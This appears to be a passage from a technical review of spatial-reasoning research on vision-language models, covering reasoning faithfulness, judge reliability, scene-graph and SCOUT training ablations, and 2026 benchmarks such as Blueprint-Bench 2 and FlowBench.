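| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 24.6 |

Four models answered at least 79% of the questions correctly, but at least 39% of their correct answers came with poorly supported reasoning. InternVL3.5-8B's reasoning chains were seven times as long as the reference chains and overlapped with them no more when its answers were right than when they were wrong.

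"Unfaithful" here means only that the text doesn't match the relations in the scene graph, for instance because it restates the question. A model could still have identified the relation correctly and explained it badly. Commercial models may also show only part of their reasoning, as GPT-5 does, so a short trace given to a judge may be incomplete.

The judge is another weak point. It is one of the nine systems, and a related Claude model wrote the reference chains. A second judge, GPT-5.6, was stricter but ranked the systems similarly (rank correlation 0.88). On 198 items that people also scored, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the correlation was only 0.44. Individual verdicts are therefore noisy, and the exact rates depend on the judge.

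Fine-tuning on 28,350 questions with reasoning chains based on scene graphs raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 6.2 points. In the table, accuracy rose only on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and fell on those whose correct answer is "no". Because "yes" is correct for 63% of the test, a model can raise its score by answering "yes" more often. If the test had equal numbers of each answer, the 8B model's gain would shrink to 4.0 points, and the 4B model's would shrink from 3.8 to 0.3.

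The fine-tuned 4B model also did worse on other spatial tests. Its score fell from 45.3% to 38.0% on ERQA, a robotics benchmark, and from 79.1% to 75.7% on EmbSpatial. After training, every answer opened with "Looking at...", and on ERQA its reasoning chains shrank to 15% of their earlier length.

### Is it the structure or the training?

Sousa and colleagues' main results don't include a model trained on the answers alone, so it's unclear from them whether the scene-graph reasoning caused the gain. *SCOUT* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of reasoning from that of training on answers. In it, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to write a caption, a list of the key objects with their boxes and depths, an analysis, and the answer, in that order.

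The model first learned this format from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded five things:

- correct boxes, with a penalty for listing too many objects
- correct depths
- an analysis from which a second model could reach the right answer without seeing the picture
- the right answer
- the right format

Ordinary reinforcement learning of this kind gives the whole reply one score, so a model that lists the objects well but analyzes them badly gets the same signal for both parts. SCOUT applies the box and depth rewards to the part of the reply that lists the objects, and the analysis reward to the analysis. The final answer still has most of the weight in each part's reward.

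The paper compares partial versions to show what each ingredient adds. The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six benchmarks. The first row is calculated from the paper's separate scores.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.4% |
| Examples of the structured chain only | 55.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with plain chain-of-thought | 63.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with the structured chain, no rewards for steps | 65.2% |
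| The same with rewards for steps, but one score for the whole reply | 65.2% |
| Full method | 67.9% |

Of the 11.6-point gain, 7.5 points come from reinforcement learning with ordinary reasoning. The structure adds 1.3 points. Rewarding its steps adds another 2.8, but only when each reward applies to its own part of the reply. About half of the full method's lead over plain reasoning comes from one benchmark, a BLINK depth test, where the score rose from 65.3% to 77.4%. This makes sense because the structured chain requires the model to write down depths.

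These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues report the best of several saved versions of the model, and their training material draws on EmbSpatial, which is also one of the six tests. The training also hurt some results on video. On VSI-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 40.5 to 29.4 on questions with numerical answers, although it rose 3 points on multiple-choice questions.

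SpatialThinker, the earlier method that trains a model to write scene graphs, starts from the same models as SCOUT. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, SCOUT scored 8 to 11 points higher than SpatialThinker on three general benchmarks, but only 0.3 points higher on three harder ones.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran the control missing from *SpatialChain*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about simulated rooms, once with answers only and once with written reasoning. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent when it answers the way it was trained to.

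| Qwen3-VL-8B | Simulated rooms | Tabletop photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct answer | 46.9 | 42.7 |
| Untrained, asked to reason | 43.4 | 49.8 |
| Trained on answers | 76.3 | 59.6 |
| Trained on written reasoning | 57.4 | 47.8 |

Training on answers was far more effective, and the gains carried over to photographs the model had not trained on. Training on written reasoning left the model slightly worse on photographs than the untrained model was when asked to reason. SCOUT's model also got slightly worse when it was trained only to copy structured chains. MindCube's results with trained maps are consistent with this, since training on questions and answers alone accounted for 15 of the 20 points gained.

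So most of the gain comes from training, and the structure adds a smaller part when training also rewards the structured steps. Training on reasoning doesn't always help, though. Most of the open reasoning models that Kancheti and colleagues tested scored below the models they were built from.

### Where the newest models stand

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent looks at about 20 interior photographs of an apartment and draws its floor plan. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next. The score mostly measures whether the right rooms connect, on a scale where 0 is a random plan and 1 is a perfect one. On the October 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as people. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497. GPT-5.5, one of the three strongest models when the benchmark came out in May, scored 0.362.

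The tie with people is approximate, because people drew plans for only 12 of the apartments. The scoring also accepts rotated and mirrored plans, so swapping left and right doesn't lower a plan's score. Blueprint-Bench 2 does not compare prompts, so it can't show whether a different instruction would change these models' scores.

The newer *FlowBench*, from November 2026, allows a comparison by spatial relation. On the tabletop photographs, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 88.9% at maximum effort, while twelve volunteers from the researchers' lab scored 77.2%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, and the photographs come from public robot videos that the models may have seen in training.

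In the simulated rooms, people scored 64.2% and GPT-6 Astra 60.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. On questions about left and right, GPT-6 Astra scored 95% on the photographs and 98% in the rooms. When it had to pick the three objects nearest to a given object, it scored 95% on the photographs but only 23% in the rooms. People's scores fell almost as far, from 87% to 25%, which suggests that distances are hard to judge from a single picture of a room.

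In *Same Space or Not*, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored less than half as high as people did at comparing several views of a room.
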